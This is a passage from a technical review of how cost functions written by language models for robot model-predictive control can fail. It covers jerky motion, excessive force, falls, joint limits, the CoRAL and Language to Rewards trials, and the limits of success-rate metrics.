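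Jerky motion can also have causes outside the cost. In *Whole-Body Model-Predictive Control of Legged Robots with MuJoCo*, Zhang, Howell and colleagues (2025) found that the planner produced jerky commands while a four-legged robot was just standing, because the simulator's default contact settings made its feet slip. They considered these commands potentially dangerous on hardware. Changing one setting solved the problem but doubled the time for each plan update to about 20 milliseconds.

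An inaccurate model of the robot can have a similar effect. *Frequency-Aware Model Predictive Control* (2018) explains that an optimizer that fully exploits its model can plan motions the real robot can't perform, because the model omits things such as the motors' limited response. The paper reshapes the cost so that plans stay within what the motors can follow. With this change, the legged robot ANYmal followed its plans more closely. Yu and colleagues' finding may also have come from both costs that omitted speed and a simulated arm that could do more than the real one.

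### Unintended contact and excessive force

If a cost doesn't penalize collisions, the optimizer can use them to reach targets it otherwise couldn't. *STORM* (2021), which presents a planner for robot arms with a hand-written cost, tested this directly on five target poses in which the arm would collide with itself. It compared the planner with and without a penalty for these collisions. With the penalty, the arm never hit itself, but it didn't reach the targets either.

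The closest case with costs written by a language model is the simulated block stacking by Ismail and colleagues. Collisions were common until GPT-4 wrote hard constraints as well as costs.

A collision penalty may still fail to distinguish a light touch from a hard hit. In *Real-Time Dynamics-Based Torque-Sampling MPPI for Compliant and Force Aware Manipulation* (2026), the hand-written penalty adds a fixed amount whenever two bodies are closer than a safety distance, so a hard collision adds no more per time step than a near miss within that distance. If every useful route passes that close, this penalty gives the planner no reason to prefer a gentle one.

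The paper therefore scores the force at the hand separately:

$$C_{\text{force}} = W_f\,\lVert F_{\text{des}} - F\rVert^2 + W_r\,\lVert F\rVert^2$$

The first part penalizes departures from a desired force, and the second penalizes force in general. Considered alone, their sum is lowest when the force is *W*<sub>f</sub>/(*W*<sub>f</sub> + *W*<sub>r</sub>) times the desired force. If *W*<sub>r</sub> is a tenth of *W*<sub>f</sub> and the desired force is 5 N, the planner targets about 4.5 N, which is gentler but less accurate.

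If the cost has no force term, an arm may press much too hard against an obstacle. Many arms use impedance control, which makes the arm behave like a spring stretched toward the commanded position. With a stiffness of 500 N/m, a command 2 cm beyond a surface produces a steady push of 10 N, and one 10 cm beyond it produces 50 N. If the surface gives a little, pressing harder brings the hand closer to its target and lowers the cost. Pressing harder on a rigid surface gains nothing, but a cost that ignores force doesn't penalize it either.

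*Collision-Aware Humanoid Whole-Body Control under Imperfect Tracking Targets* (2026) measured this effect for humanoid robots, though not for costs written by a language model. Some controllers kept following their target motion through contact, which kept them close to the target but led to larger collision forces. A controller that departed from the target near obstacles nearly eliminated torso collisions. Judging these controllers only by how closely they tracked the target could therefore favor the ones that collided with more force.

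A language model can handle force well when the instruction mentions it. Cicek and colleagues asked for a push within a given range of force, and the arm held the force near 5 N in the real trial they show. Nine of ten such trials succeeded. No published trial appears to document damage or injury from excessive force under a model-written cost.

### Falls and unsafe posture

For a legged robot, the weights determine how far it will tilt to gain something else. In Language to Rewards, the default weight is 1.0 for an error in body height and 0.1 for an error in roll. The system squares both errors and measures angles in radians. Removing a height error of 10 cm therefore saves as much as a roll of θ adds when

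$$1.0 \times 0.10^2 = 0.1 \times \theta^2$$

This gives θ = 0.316 radians, so from a level position the planner would allow up to about 18 degrees of roll to remove the height error. For a 20 cm error, the limit is 36 degrees. These angles are calculated, and Yu and colleagues report no fall from such a roll. A four-legged robot may well keep its footing at 18 degrees.

The same weights penalize a fall only lightly. Suppose the robot lies on its side at its target location, with its body 20 cm too low and rolled by 90 degrees. The height error adds 0.04 to the cost and the roll adds 0.25, for a total of 0.29. On these terms alone, a robot standing upright a meter short of the target has a slightly higher cost, 0.30. Targets for the feet could change the comparison, and the planner would choose a fall only if it found one that brought the robot closer to the target within its planning horizon.

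The closest documented case is in *MuJoCo MPC for Humanoid Control* (Meser, Bhatt and colleagues, 2024). The paper used the same planning tool as Language to Rewards, but with rewards that engineers had written for HumanoidBench, a set of simulated tasks for the Unitree H1 humanoid. One task is to push a box to a target. The reward emphasized only getting the box there quickly, and the planner drove the robot into postures from which it couldn't recover. The standard test ends when the box arrives, so the loss of balance didn't count.

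The walking task normally ends after two seconds, and the robot scored fairly well over that time. When Meser and colleagues let it continue, the median reward dropped almost to zero. They then added seven stabilizing terms:

- the height of the head
- the height of the pelvis above the feet
- the speed of the center of mass
- whether the center of mass is above the area between the feet
- deviation from a standard posture
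- the direction the robot faces
- the size of the motor commands

They also scored the object's distance to its target and each hand's distance to the object separately. With the new cost, the robot kept walking at the maximum reward. In the standing task, the average squared joint speed fell from 1.49 to 0.01, so the original reward had kept the joints moving while the robot was supposed to stand. In the pushing task, joint speeds hardly changed.

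The planner simulated only 0.35 seconds ahead in the walking task, so it could hardly predict a fall that took longer. Terms for posture and balance raise the cost well before the robot hits the ground, so adding them may have made up for the short horizon as well as for an incomplete reward.

Engineers who write costs for walking robots often include some of these terms. In *Learning Modular Robot Control Policies*, Whitman, Travers and Choset (2021) wanted their robots to move at a given velocity, but also penalized roll, pitch, height errors, large commands and rapid changes in command.

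A controller can also score well while moving strangely, even if it doesn't fall. *Hierarchical World Models as Visual Whole-Body Humanoid Controllers* (2024) reports that TD-MPC2 earned more reward than its rival at climbing simulated stairs, but with a far less natural gait, and calls this reward hacking. A large majority of the people who compared the two methods' motions found the rival's more natural. An unnatural gait isn't necessarily unsafe, so this is weaker evidence than the humanoid that couldn't recover.

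Zhang and colleagues recorded a brief failure of a real, full-sized H1 humanoid while it trotted in place, and an overhead gantry held it up. Their hand-written cost included terms for balance, an upright torso and posture. The robot failed when it followed its plan without corrections between updates, but it didn't fail during the same period in a comparison run with those corrections. This is only one run of each kind, but it gives no reason to blame the cost.

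No published trial appears to document a fall caused by a model-written cost. The most likely place to find one is a task in Language to Rewards where the four-legged robot had to stand on its back feet "like a human". GPT-4 set targets for the torso's height, angles and position and for the height of each foot, but none for balance, which the menu didn't include. Success on this task varied more than on most others even when the code stayed the same, but Yu and colleagues don't break the failures down by cause.

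### Joints at their limits

Each joint has a limited range of positions, a top speed and a maximum torque (turning force). An optimizer can make the robot reach farther, finish sooner or push harder by running joints at these limits. If the cost has no term for staying clear of the limits, the robot may spend long periods at them.

GPT-4o's cost for the cutting board shows how this could happen. Once the robot is ready to pick up the board, each centimeter of height lowers the cost by up to 0.32. The formula has no target height, so the cost keeps falling as the board rises. The lowest-cost posture therefore probably holds the board about as high as the arm can reach, where one or more joints may be near the end of their travel. This prediction again comes from the formula, and no published trial appears to document a joint that a model-written cost damaged or held at its limit.

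Planners with hand-written costs reach these limits on real robots. *Perceptive Locomotion through Whole-Body MPC and Optimal Region Selection* (2023) reports that a four-legged robot reached the torque limit of at least one motor in every step-climbing experiment. While it crossed a gap, one hind leg reached the limit at both the hip and the knee. The planner reduced the torque by leaning the body forward and lowering it until the leg reached its position limit. The robot was doing a hard task as intended, so reaching a limit does not by itself show that the cost is bad.

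Staying near a limit for a long time can be more serious. *Whole-Body Inverse Dynamics MPC for Legged Loco-Manipulation* (2025) describes a four-legged robot that pulled loads with an arm. It could pull 14 kg in simulation, but on the real robot one arm joint overheated, and the demonstrations stopped at 10 kg. Heating in an electric motor grows roughly with the square of the torque, so if torque rises in proportion to the load, pulling 14 kg heats the joint about twice as much as pulling 10 kg.

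Leaving out a torque constraint doesn't always make a robot exceed its torque limit. In *Whole-Body Nonlinear Model Predictive Control Through Contacts for Quadrupeds* (2017), ANYmal performed repeated squat jumps without an added torque constraint and stayed well below its 40 Nm limit. The planner had the robot lower its body and bend its knees before each jump, which reduced the peak torque for a given jump height.

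When engineers do penalize joint limits, a large weight can give less protection than it seems to. *TACTIC* (2026), a controller for arms that touch their surroundings, gives joint limits and self-collisions a weight of 1,000, compared with 15 for the hand's orientation and 10 for its position. The joint penalty begins only when the joint is within 2.5% of its range from the limit. For a joint with a range of 2 radians, that margin is 0.05 radians, so reaching the limit costs 1,000 × 0.05² = 2.5. The position term divides the error by a fixed length before squaring it, so an error of half that length also costs 2.5. The planner would therefore push the joint to its limit to remove any larger position error, even though the joint-limit weight is 100 times the position weight.

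Trained policies can have the same problem. *ROBEL* (2019), a set of robot learning tasks, counts violations of position, speed and torque limits separately from success. Two kinds of trained agent solved the task but violated these limits many times.

### Why limits on commands aren't enough

Clipping commands to the motors' range caps how hard a motor can push at any moment, but an impact releases energy that the motor built up over a longer time.

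Suppose the motors can push the hand with at most 30 N. If they push that hard over 40 cm, the hand gains 12 joules (ignoring friction and the motors' top speed). If it then hits something rigid and stops within 5 mm, the average force is 12 / 0.005 = 2,400 N, or 80 times the limit. This ratio is the distance over which the hand sped up divided by the distance in which it stops. Limiting the hand's speed helps much more than limiting the motors' force. With a moving mass of 3 kg, a hand that travels at 0.3 m/s carries 0.135 joules, and stopping it within 5 mm takes an average force of 27 N.

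A limit on commands also applies to each moment separately, so it allows the maximum torque for ten minutes as well as for a hundredth of a second. If the cost rewards pulling harder or reaching farther, the best permitted command may be the maximum in every cycle, and the joint then heats up even though each command is within the limit.

The physical behavior that a command limit prevents depends on what the planner commands. Cicek and colleagues' planner commands small changes in the hand's position ten times a second. Limiting each change to 5 cm would keep the commanded speed below about 0.5 m/s. But when something blocks the hand, the force depends on the stiffness of the joint controller, which this limit doesn't set.

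A hard constraint prevents the planner from exceeding a limit to reduce other costs. In the drawer example, the planner incurred a speed penalty and moved the hand at 1.07 m/s. If 0.3 m/s were a hard limit on the hand's speed, the reach would take 1.3 seconds instead of 0.4. Moving quickly would still lower the total cost, so the planner would probably stay at 0.3 m/s for the whole reach. Engineers therefore have to set a hard limit at a level that is safe to sustain, not just safe for a moment.

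Even then, the real robot may exceed a limit that the plan stays within. The robot that crossed the gap exceeded its torque limit by a few newton-meters, partly because the controller executing the plan guaranteed the limits only near the planned motion.

The constraint must also cover the quantity that causes the harm. *Learning-Guided Force-Feedback Model Predictive Control with Obstacle Avoidance for Robotic Deburring* (2026) describes a robot that smooths the rough edges of drilled holes. It has hard constraints on its joints, its torques and its distance from obstacles, but the force of the tool on the workpiece is only a term in the cost, so the planner can still accept a less accurate force to get a better position. Likewise, a hard limit on torque at each moment may not keep a motor cool. Heat builds up over far longer than the second or so that a typical plan covers, so keeping the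 motor cool would take a lower limit for sustained loads or a planner that tracks temperature.

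## What do the reported failures show, and was the cost at fault?

When a robot overheats a joint or knocks over a cup, the cause may be a bad cost, a planner that searched poorly, or a physics model that predicted the wrong outcome. Rewriting the cost won't fix a failure caused by, for example, incorrect friction in the simulation.

Ng's Stanford lecture slides, *Advice for applying Machine Learning*, describe a way to tell these causes apart. In his example, a helicopter's automatic controller flies worse than a human pilot. If the controller flies well in the simulator but badly in the air, the simulator is at fault. Otherwise, an engineer scores the pilot's flight under the controller's cost. If the pilot's flight has a lower cost than the controller's, the optimizer missed a better motion. If its cost is the same or higher, the cost is at fault, because minimizing it doesn't produce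 good flying.

For a robot that plans as it moves, the test compares three values of the stated cost: the value the planner predicted for its plan, the value for the executed motion, and the value the wanted motion would have had. In the earlier drawer example, the cost is 5*d*² + 10(*q* − 1)², added up over two seconds, with the hand already on the handle. If the person wanted a steady pull lasting the full two seconds, that motion would have a total cost of 6.7.

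| What happens | Predicted cost | Actual cost | Cost of the wanted pull | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The arm yanks the drawer open in 0.4 seconds | 1.3 | 1.3 | 6.7 | exploited cost |
| The hand rests on the handle and doesn't pull | 20 | 20 | 6.7 | weak optimizer |
| The arm starts a yank, but the hand slips off and the drawer stays shut | 1.3 | 20 or more | 6.7 | wrong physics model |

A failure can have more than one cause. In the last row, the planned yank was an exploit, and the slip kept it from happening. The length of time over which motions are scored also matters. Staying behind a slow driver gave the simulated car a lower cost over the five steps it looked ahead but a higher cost over the whole drive, so neither the cost nor the search was wrong on its own.

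The test also needs an example of the wanted motion. Ng got one from a human pilot, but one usually doesn't exist for a new instruction, which is much of the reason for having a language model write a cost. Most papers therefore give only some of the numbers the test needs. For example, *Structured Perception Representations for Off-road Dynamics Learning* attributes the off-road robot's cutting of the corner to both the cost and the search. Using the same cost to score a drive along the path would show which mattered more.

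### Exploiting the physics model

A planner can exploit errors in its physics model much as it exploits errors in its cost. In *Regularizing Trajectory Optimization with Denoising Autoencoders*, Boney, Di Palo and colleagues (2019) studied planners that use a neural network, trained on recorded data, to predict how the world responds to commands. In one test, the planner controlled three valves on a simulated chemical reactor and had to raise production from 100 to 130 kilomoles per hour while keeping the pressure below 300 kPa. It changed the valve settings abruptly, the reactor behaved very differently from the prediction, and the pressure exceeded the limit.

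The large gap between prediction and outcome points to the learned model as the cause, though someone watching those valves might have blamed the cost for lacking a smoothness term. The network had learned from data from ordinary controllers, and the optimizer found commands unlike any in that data, for which the network wrongly predicted good results.

Boney and colleagues found the same problem in Half-cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. The planners had the correct reward formula, so a misspecified reward can't explain the result. The planner that used derivatives failed completely because its commands drove the simulator into unstable states. The one that used random samples did better, scoring about 10,955 on average. In a much simpler task, balancing a pole on a cart, neither planner exploited errors.

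To address this, Boney and colleagues also penalized the error of a denoising autoencoder, a network that learns to remove noise from recorded motions. The network reproduces familiar motions well and unfamiliar ones badly, so a large error suggests that the learned model's predictions may be unreliable. With this penalty, the average scores rose to 12,796 for the planner that used derivatives and 12,967 for the one that used samples.

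They also argue that a more efficient optimizer is more likely to have this problem, and that replanning makes it worse because each cycle further optimizes the previous plan. Replanning corrects the robot's position but not the model that makes the predictions.

Planners that use costs written by language models mostly rely on a physics simulator instead of a learned network, but the simulator still needs estimates of mass, friction and position. Lu and colleagues, for example, suspect that wrong friction estimates caused many of the poor grasps by their real arm.

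### The CoRAL trials

Cicek and colleagues give the most detailed account of how costs written by a language model fail. In their system, CoRAL, a model that interprets images estimates each object's mass and friction. A language model then writes the cost and suggests where the robot should touch the object. If the robot keeps failing, the language model receives a record of the attempt and revises the cost, the contact region or the physical estimates. CoRAL stores costs that worked and reuses them for similar tasks.

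They tested six tasks in simulation:

- push a cutting board until its handle sticks out over the table edge, then pick it up
- pick up a box
- pick and place an object among clutter
- push an object with steady force
- flip a box
- flip a box by pressing it against a wall

Each controller had ten trials per task, with random object positions, masses and friction, and varying box and board sizes. Cicek and colleagues compared CoRAL with Language to Rewards, costs written by a human expert, and the developers' released versions of two trained policies, OpenVLA-OFT and π<sub>0.5</sub>. They also removed parts of CoRAL one at a time. The numbers are successes out of ten.

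| Controller | Board | Pick box | Clutter | Steady force | Flip box | Flip with wall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoRAL | 5 | 10 | 10 | 9 | 9 | 7 |
| CoRAL without memory | 2 | 10 | 9 | 9 | 7 | 5 |
| CoRAL without revision | 0 | 10 | 3 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| CoRAL with one model for both seeing and planning | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| CoRAL without object tracking | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Expert, one cost per task | 0 | 10 | 10 | 9 | 9 | 3 |
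| Expert, separate cost for each stage | 8 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 9 |
| Language to Rewards | 0 | 10 | 9 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 0 | 10 | 9 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| π<sub>0.5</sub> | 0 | 10 | 8 | 0 | 3 | 0 |

The expert's results show that a cost can fail even when no language model wrote it. With a single cost per task, the expert never got the robot to pick up the board, and got it to flip the box against the wall only three times. With a separate cost for each stage, the expert succeeded eight times with the board and nine with the box. The costs were the main change, so the single costs were probably inadequate, but the planner didn't necessarily exploit them. A cost for lifting the board may not lead the planner to push it toward the edge first if the benefit comes after the planning horizon.

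Without revision, CoRAL succeeded in 25 of 60 trials instead of 50. That alone doesn't show that the original costs were bad, since revision can also correct the physical estimates. For the cutting board, Cicek and colleagues blame slightly wrong friction estimates, which made the board slip or end up somewhere unexpected, so the grasp failed.

CoRAL succeeded in 46 of 60 trials on a real arm, with a motion-capture system tracking the objects. It picked up the board four times, flipped the box seven times and flipped it against the wall six times.

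### Flaws in the generated costs

Cicek and colleagues name two ways the language model's costs went wrong. One is unbalanced weights, such as weighting distance to the target 1,000 times as heavily as contact with the object. If the distance term is squared and in meters, and the target is 10 cm away, the planner would give up contact for about 5 mm of progress.

To prevent this, they told the language model to justify the importance of each term and keep the weights in a comparable range, typically 0.1 to 10. But only two of the ten weights fall in that range in the complete cost printed in their supplement, which is for the cutting board. *Language-Driven Cost Optimization for Autonomous Driving* (Martinez-Baselga, Mustafa and Alonso-Mora, 2026) enforces a range in software instead. The language model may choose only whole numbers from 1 to 10, which the software rescales with constants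 set by an expert. The language model can therefore change the expert's balance between two terms by a factor of at most 10.

The other flaw is a faulty condition for moving to the next stage. For the cutting board, the supplement gives this example of an incomplete condition:

$$d_{\text{edge}} > \tau$$

Here *d*<sub>edge</sub> is how far the edge of the board extends past the table, and τ is a small threshold. A board that sticks out by a centimeter may satisfy the condition even though the gripper has no room to grasp it. The edge that the formula measures may not even be the one with the handle. The supplement suggests a better version:

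$$d_{\text{handle}} > \tau_{\text{grasp}} \quad \text{and} \quad \lVert \dot{x}_{\text{board}} \rVert < \epsilon_v$$

Switching from pushing to picking requires the handle to stick out far enough to grasp and the board to have nearly stopped sliding. With an incomplete switching condition, the robot would start minimizing the picking cost too early and fail, even if the costs for pushing and picking were both sound.

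Fewer than 10% of trials reportedly had such errors. If that figure refers to the 60 simulated trials of the full system, at most five trials had them. But the system failed only ten of those 60 trials, so faulty conditions could account for anywhere from none to half of the failures.

They consider these flaws easy to detect because the cost of the simulated motions stays high or the object doesn't move toward the intended subgoal. A persistently high cost can reveal a weak search or an unreachable target, but it wouldn't reveal exploitation, which lowers the cost. Revision also starts only after repeated failure. If the arm slams into the board but still picks it up, the system counts the attempt as a success and may store the cost in memory for reuse.

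The supplement also prints the language model's diagnosis after repeated failures to flip the box against the wall. It says the cost put too little weight on the box's orientation, on touching the wall and on raising the box. The language model increased those weights, adjusted the penalties on distance and loosened the threshold for a correct orientation. Cicek and colleagues call the diagnosis correct. However, the prompt had given the language model the code, said it was failing and asked why, while a different prompt handles wrong masses and friction. The diagnosis is plausible, but it isn't independent evidence that the cost was at fault. The paper also doesn't compare the cost of the failed motion with that of a successful flip.

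### Wrong masses, friction and positions

Cicek and colleagues also tested the physics model directly. In one experiment, they started the planner with a mass of 2 kg and a friction coefficient of 0.9 for a cutting board, when the true values were 0.25 kg and 0.5. After several revisions, the language model's estimates came close to the true values in simulation and on the real robot.

Before the revisions, the planner's simulation greatly overstated the force needed to slide the board along the table. That force is roughly the friction coefficient times the board's weight, which gives about 17.7 N in the simulation and about 1.2 N for the true board. An arm that pushed with the planned force could therefore send the board flying even if the cost was perfect. Cicek and colleagues don't report such an accident, and the actual force would depend on the joint controller.

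A second experiment varied the board's mass between 0.4 and 0.8 kg and its friction between 0.3 and 0.6. Across 100 samples, the first estimates were off by an average of 0.29 kg for mass and 0.14 for friction. Four rounds of revision reduced these errors to 0.11 kg and 0.06.

They then replaced some of the estimates with the true values. Ng recommends this for any system made of several parts, because the improvement shows how much each part's errors matter.

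| What the planner received for the board task | Successes out of ten |
|---|---|
| Estimated mass and friction, without revision | 2 |
| Estimated mass and friction, with revision | 5 |
| True mass and friction | 5 |
| True positions | 7 |
| True positions, mass and friction | 8 |

Cicek and colleagues conclude that position errors were the main obstacle in this task. The tracking software was within 5 mm in 88% of camera frames, but it briefly lost the board when the hand covered it, which raised the average error to 13 mm. The next planning cycle can correct for the change in sliding distance caused by a wrong friction value, but a wrong position makes that cycle start from the wrong place.

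With only ten trials per row, a gap like the one between 5 and 8 successes would arise about a third of the time even if both settings were equally good. Still, the pattern fits CoRAL's complete failure without object tracking. Two trials failed even with all the true values, so the cost, the search or the simulator must also have caused some failures.

### Searching without a hint

Another CoRAL experiment points to a weak search. For the flip against the wall, Cicek and colleagues compared the full system with a version in which the language model wrote a cost but didn't suggest where to touch the box. With the suggestion, the hand went straight to the right corner and finished in 32 steps and 1.33 m of travel. Without it, the hand wandered the workspace for 199 steps and 3.69 m.

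The wandering apparently occurred because the planner had trouble finding a good motion. A badly written cost might produce similar erratic motion, but exploitation would have driven the planner's cost down, and it stayed high and unstable throughout. The comparison is somewhat confounded, because CoRAL turns the suggested contact point into an extra cost term that draws the hand toward it, so removing the suggestion also made the cost less informative.

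### The Language to Rewards evaluation

A similar explanation applies to the drawer costs that left out the hand, which came from the version of Language to Rewards without the motion descriptor. The code that Yu and colleagues print from that version for "turn on the faucet" has the same gap, with one term for the faucet and none for the hand. Under such a cost, opening the drawer still scores better than leaving it shut, so by Ng's test the optimizer failed to find the better motion. The practical remedy, however, was to add a term that draws the hand to the handle. Changing the cost may therefore be the easiest repair even when the optimizer is at fault.

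Yu and colleagues designed their 2023 evaluation to partly separate the language model's effect on the results from the planner's. GPT-4 wrote ten costs for each of 17 tasks, nine for a four-legged robot and eight for an arm with a hand. They ran each cost 50 times, for 8,500 runs in total. If results differ between the ten costs for a task, that points to the language model, while variation between runs of the same cost points to the planner.

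On most tasks, the planner succeeded almost every time once it had a suitable cost. Results varied more when the robot had to stand on two legs or set a banana upright, which require quicker or more precise movement. The full system did better than both alternatives on 11 of the 17 tasks and about as well on the rest.

They also report a pass rate, the share of tasks the system can solve if someone generates several costs and keeps the best. The pass rate is useful for a researcher who can try ten costs in simulation, but it doesn't apply to a robot that runs the first cost it receives.

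### What success rates leave out

All these results depend on what counts as success. In Language to Rewards, lifting an object succeeded if it stayed above 0.4 m for one second, and moving an object succeeded if it ended up within 10 cm of its target. "Touch the object" succeeded on any contact, however forceful. "Roll over" required the four-legged robot's belly to face up, so a robot that fell on its back could pass. None of the criteria for the arm counted collisions, abrupt motion, dropped objects or torque, so they did not detect movements that were too violent for real hardware. Yu and colleagues later added a penalty for those movements.

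Cicek and colleagues also mainly counted successes. The steady push is a partial exception because that task was about force. For the other five tasks, the tables don't show whether the arm moved gently or hit objects on its way.

Success rates can miss other differences in performance, as Wang, Ung and colleagues (2025) found in *RoboEval*. They tested trained policies, not planners, on eight simulated two-arm tasks. The policy with the highest success rate was also the best in only 34 of 104 comparisons on other measures. On a box-packing task, two policies succeeded in 54% and 48% of runs, but the second had a quarter of the jerk and took much shorter paths.

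Jerk is how abruptly acceleration changes. Wang and colleagues average it over the run, estimating it at each step from four successive positions of the hand, *x*<sub>1</sub> to *x*<sub>4</sub>, separated by time steps of Δ*t*:

$$\text{jerk} \approx \frac{\lVert (x_4 - x_1) - 3\,(x_3 - x_2)\rVert}{\Delta t^3}$$

They also count how often the robot hits itself, hits its surroundings or lets an object slip.

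Average jerk can still be low when a motion includes a brief jolt. If a ten-second motion is smooth except for a tenth of a second at 100 m/s³, the jolt adds only 1 m/s³ to the average. *Is Success All You Need?* (2026) therefore also reports the 95th percentile, the level that jerk stays below 95% of the time. This measure picks up longer periods of rough motion, but it would not detect this jolt, which lasts for only 1% of the run.

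Other researchers check every moment of the run. *Video2Sim2Real* (2026) classifies a trial as unsafe if the robot's contact force with the table ever exceeds 20 N. *RLMM-Flow* (2026) counts a run as a success only if the robot reaches its target without colliding with anything or breaking a limit on its motion. Researchers could check runs that use costs written by language models in the same way, and the contacts and forces are already available in simulation.

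Reporting all the measures separately avoids having to choose how to scale and weight them, which a combined score requires, as *Shades of Success* (2026) points out. A badly weighted score could favor a violent motion for the same reason that a badly weighted cost does.

### Code that runs but scores the wrong thing

Some researchers evaluate the code instead of the robot's motion. In *Hey Robot! Personalizing Robot Navigation through Model Predictive Control*, Martinez-Baselga, de Groot and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4o-mini write costs for a wheeled robot that drives among people. They gave it each of six requests ten times, and counted a success if the cost met the request and the code had no syntax or runtime errors. GPT-4o-mini succeeded 58 times out of 60.

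In one of the two failures, the cost had the wrong sign. The request was to maximize the distance to the closest person, but the cost minimized it. The code ran normally, but under that cost the robot would drive toward people, and only the planner's hard constraint against collisions would stop it. In the other failure, the language model hard-coded the safe distance instead of making it an adjustable parameter.

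Even one of the formulas that the paper presents as a success looks wrong. For "keep a safe distance", it gives the penalty

$$\left(\lVert o - p\rVert^2 - d_{\text{safe}}\right)^2$$

where *o* is the person's position and *p* the robot's. It applies this penalty only when ‖*o* − *p*‖² is greater than *d*<sub>safe</sub>. As printed, the formula penalizes the robot for being too far away and not for being too close. It also compares a squared distance with an ordinary one, so a setting of 1.5 m would take effect at about 1.22 m. This may be a misprint, because in the driving tests the robot did keep farther from people when the user asked for more distance. But code with either mistake would run without errors.

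The cutting-board cost from CoRAL's supplement has a similar flaw. If the system doesn't supply a contact point, the code substitutes the center of the board. The cost then favors pushing the center 6 cm past the table edge, where the board would tip and fall. CoRAL normally supplies a contact point, so the substitution may never have happened in the trials, but the code wouldn't have raised an error if it had.

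Martinez-Baselga and colleagues also measured the robot's motion in their driving tests. In 60 simulated runs along a corridor, with hard constraints against collisions, the robot hit nobody. When the instruction was to drive carefully, its average speed fell from 2.49 to 1.38 m/s, but its closest distance to a person also fell, from 0.22 to 0.15 m on average. When it was asked to stay at least 1.5 m away, its closest distance averaged 1.16 m. A test that recorded only whether the robot reached the end of the corridor without a collision would have missed both results.

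### What zero harms in 40 trials would mean

A trial that doesn't measure harm can't show that harm was absent. But even careful measurement says little if there are few trials. Suppose a robot completes 40 trials, the number Lu and colleagues ran on their real arm, and an observer who checks for every kind of harm finds none. If each trial has the same chance *p* of harm, independently of the others, the probability of seeing none is (1 − *p*)<sup>40</sup>. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with this result, statisticians usually set that probability to 5%:

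$$(1-p)^{40} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/40} \approx 7.2\%$$

A common shortcut for estimating the highest plausible rate of harm after 40 harmless trials is to divide 3 by 40, which gives 7.5%. The true rate may be far lower, or even zero. At 7.5%, a household robot that performed 20 tasks a day would cause harm about three times every two days. After 60 corridor runs without a collision, the collision rate could still be about 5%. Showing that a rate is below one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 trials without harm.

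The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent, but the 40 runs on the real arm used only 20 different sets of costs, each run twice. All 20 sets had already succeeded in simulation. If a flawed cost causes harm every time it runs, the second run adds no information. Forty harmless runs would then still be consistent with up to about 14% of cost sets that succeed in simulation being harmful.

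## Why does no training-time review catch the flaw?

When a language model writes a reward for training, the code goes through a long trial in simulation before any robot depends on it, so there are many chances to notice a mistake. In Language to Rewards, by contrast, the optimizer can start moving the robot as soon as the language model finishes writing the cost, so the first execution of a cost may also be its first test. All 20 sets of costs that Lu and colleagues ran on their real arm had already worked in simulation, but the basic design doesn't require that check.

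### Two timelines

In *Eureka*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to write training rewards for 29 simulated robot tasks. GPT-4 receives a task description and the simulator's source code, and writes 16 candidate rewards. The system trains a separate policy with each candidate that runs, and scores the policy with a measure of success that GPT-4 didn't write. It then returns the best candidate to GPT-4 with a record of how the score and each term of the reward changed during training, and GPT-4 writes 16 revised versions. For each task, Ma and colleagues ran five searches of five rounds each, for a total of 400 candidate rewards.

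One printed example shows what this process can repair. The first draft of a reward for a hand that turns an object added the distance between the object and the nearest fingertip so, as printed, it rewarded the hand for keeping its fingers away. A later version has a term that grows as the distance shrinks. The record of individual terms seems to help GPT-4 make such repairs, because the average result on nine of the tasks fell by 28.6% when GPT-4 received only the overall score.

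*Text2Reward* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that uses human feedback to revise the reward between rounds of training. The system first runs the generated code and has the language model fix any errors, which cut the share of faulty programs from 10% to almost none. After each round of training, a user watches videos of the policy and says what to change. In the paper's example, a robot opens a cabinet by pulling either the handle or the edge of the door. Pulling the edge is more likely to damage the furniture and the robot, so a user who sees this can type "use the door handles", and the language model rewrites the reward before the next round. On a cube-stacking task, fewer than three rounds of feedback raised the success rate from zero to almost 100%. Policies trained on rewards from this system later picked up and stacked cubes with a real arm.

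The table sets the two timelines side by side.

| Stage | Reward for training | Cost for a run-time optimizer |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | The model writes one or more candidate rewards | The model writes one cost |
| First trial | A policy trains with the reward in simulation | The optimizer plans with the cost, possibly on the real robot |
| Inspection | People or software examine scores, individual terms and videos | The user watches the robot move |
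| Revision | The model rewrites the reward, and training starts again | The user types a correction, and the optimizer uses the new cost at once |
| Use | The robot runs one fixed policy many times | The next instruction produces another untested cost |

*A Large Language Model-Driven Reward Design Framework via Dynamic Feedback* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2024) lists the number of revision rounds in several such systems. Eureka has five, the paper's own system (CARD) has two, and Language to Rewards has none.

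### What a user can review in a minute

*Learning to Learn Faster from Human Feedback with Language Model Predictive Control* (Liang, Xia and colleagues, 2024) gives timings for the run-time version. Its method trains a language model on past conversations with users so that it can anticipate corrections. MuJoCo MPC still generates the robots' motion, as in Language to Rewards. In the study, 35 people who were not engineers or researchers taught robots 78 tasks, mostly in simulation, by typing instructions into a chat window.

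The language model wrote 200 to 300 tokens of code per response, about 10 to 15 lines, at 100 tokens a second, so a new cost was ready in two or three seconds. The user then pressed a button to run it in the simulator or on a real robot, and the optimizer could use it immediately. The median exchange took 56 seconds, including the time to write the code, run it, watch the result and type a reply. Users spent most of that time watching the simulated robot. An exchange took 41 seconds with the four-legged robot and 97 seconds with an arm that had a three-fingered hand.

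A person reviews each cost only by watching what it makes the robot do. This is harmless in a simulator, and it can serve as a rehearsal if the simulated scene is a digital twin of the real one. In the sessions on real robots, however, the code ran directly on the robot, so a person who saw the arm knock over a cup could prevent the next collision but probably not the first.

On tasks that were not in the training data, users rated only 18.1% of the original model's responses to their corrections as good, and 26.5% of the best retrained model's. The success rate for whole sessions was higher, at 39.4% and 66.3%, because users could try up to seven times. Even the model with the best first attempts succeeded on the first try in only 41.7% of sessions, so most first costs didn't do what the user wanted.

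These figures come from PaLM 2-S, a small model from 2023, and current models would probably do much better. The ratings also don't measure safety, since they were based on whether the robot responded correctly to the latest message. A robot could get a bad rating for standing still and a good one for completing the task with a rough motion.

### A trained policy under the cost

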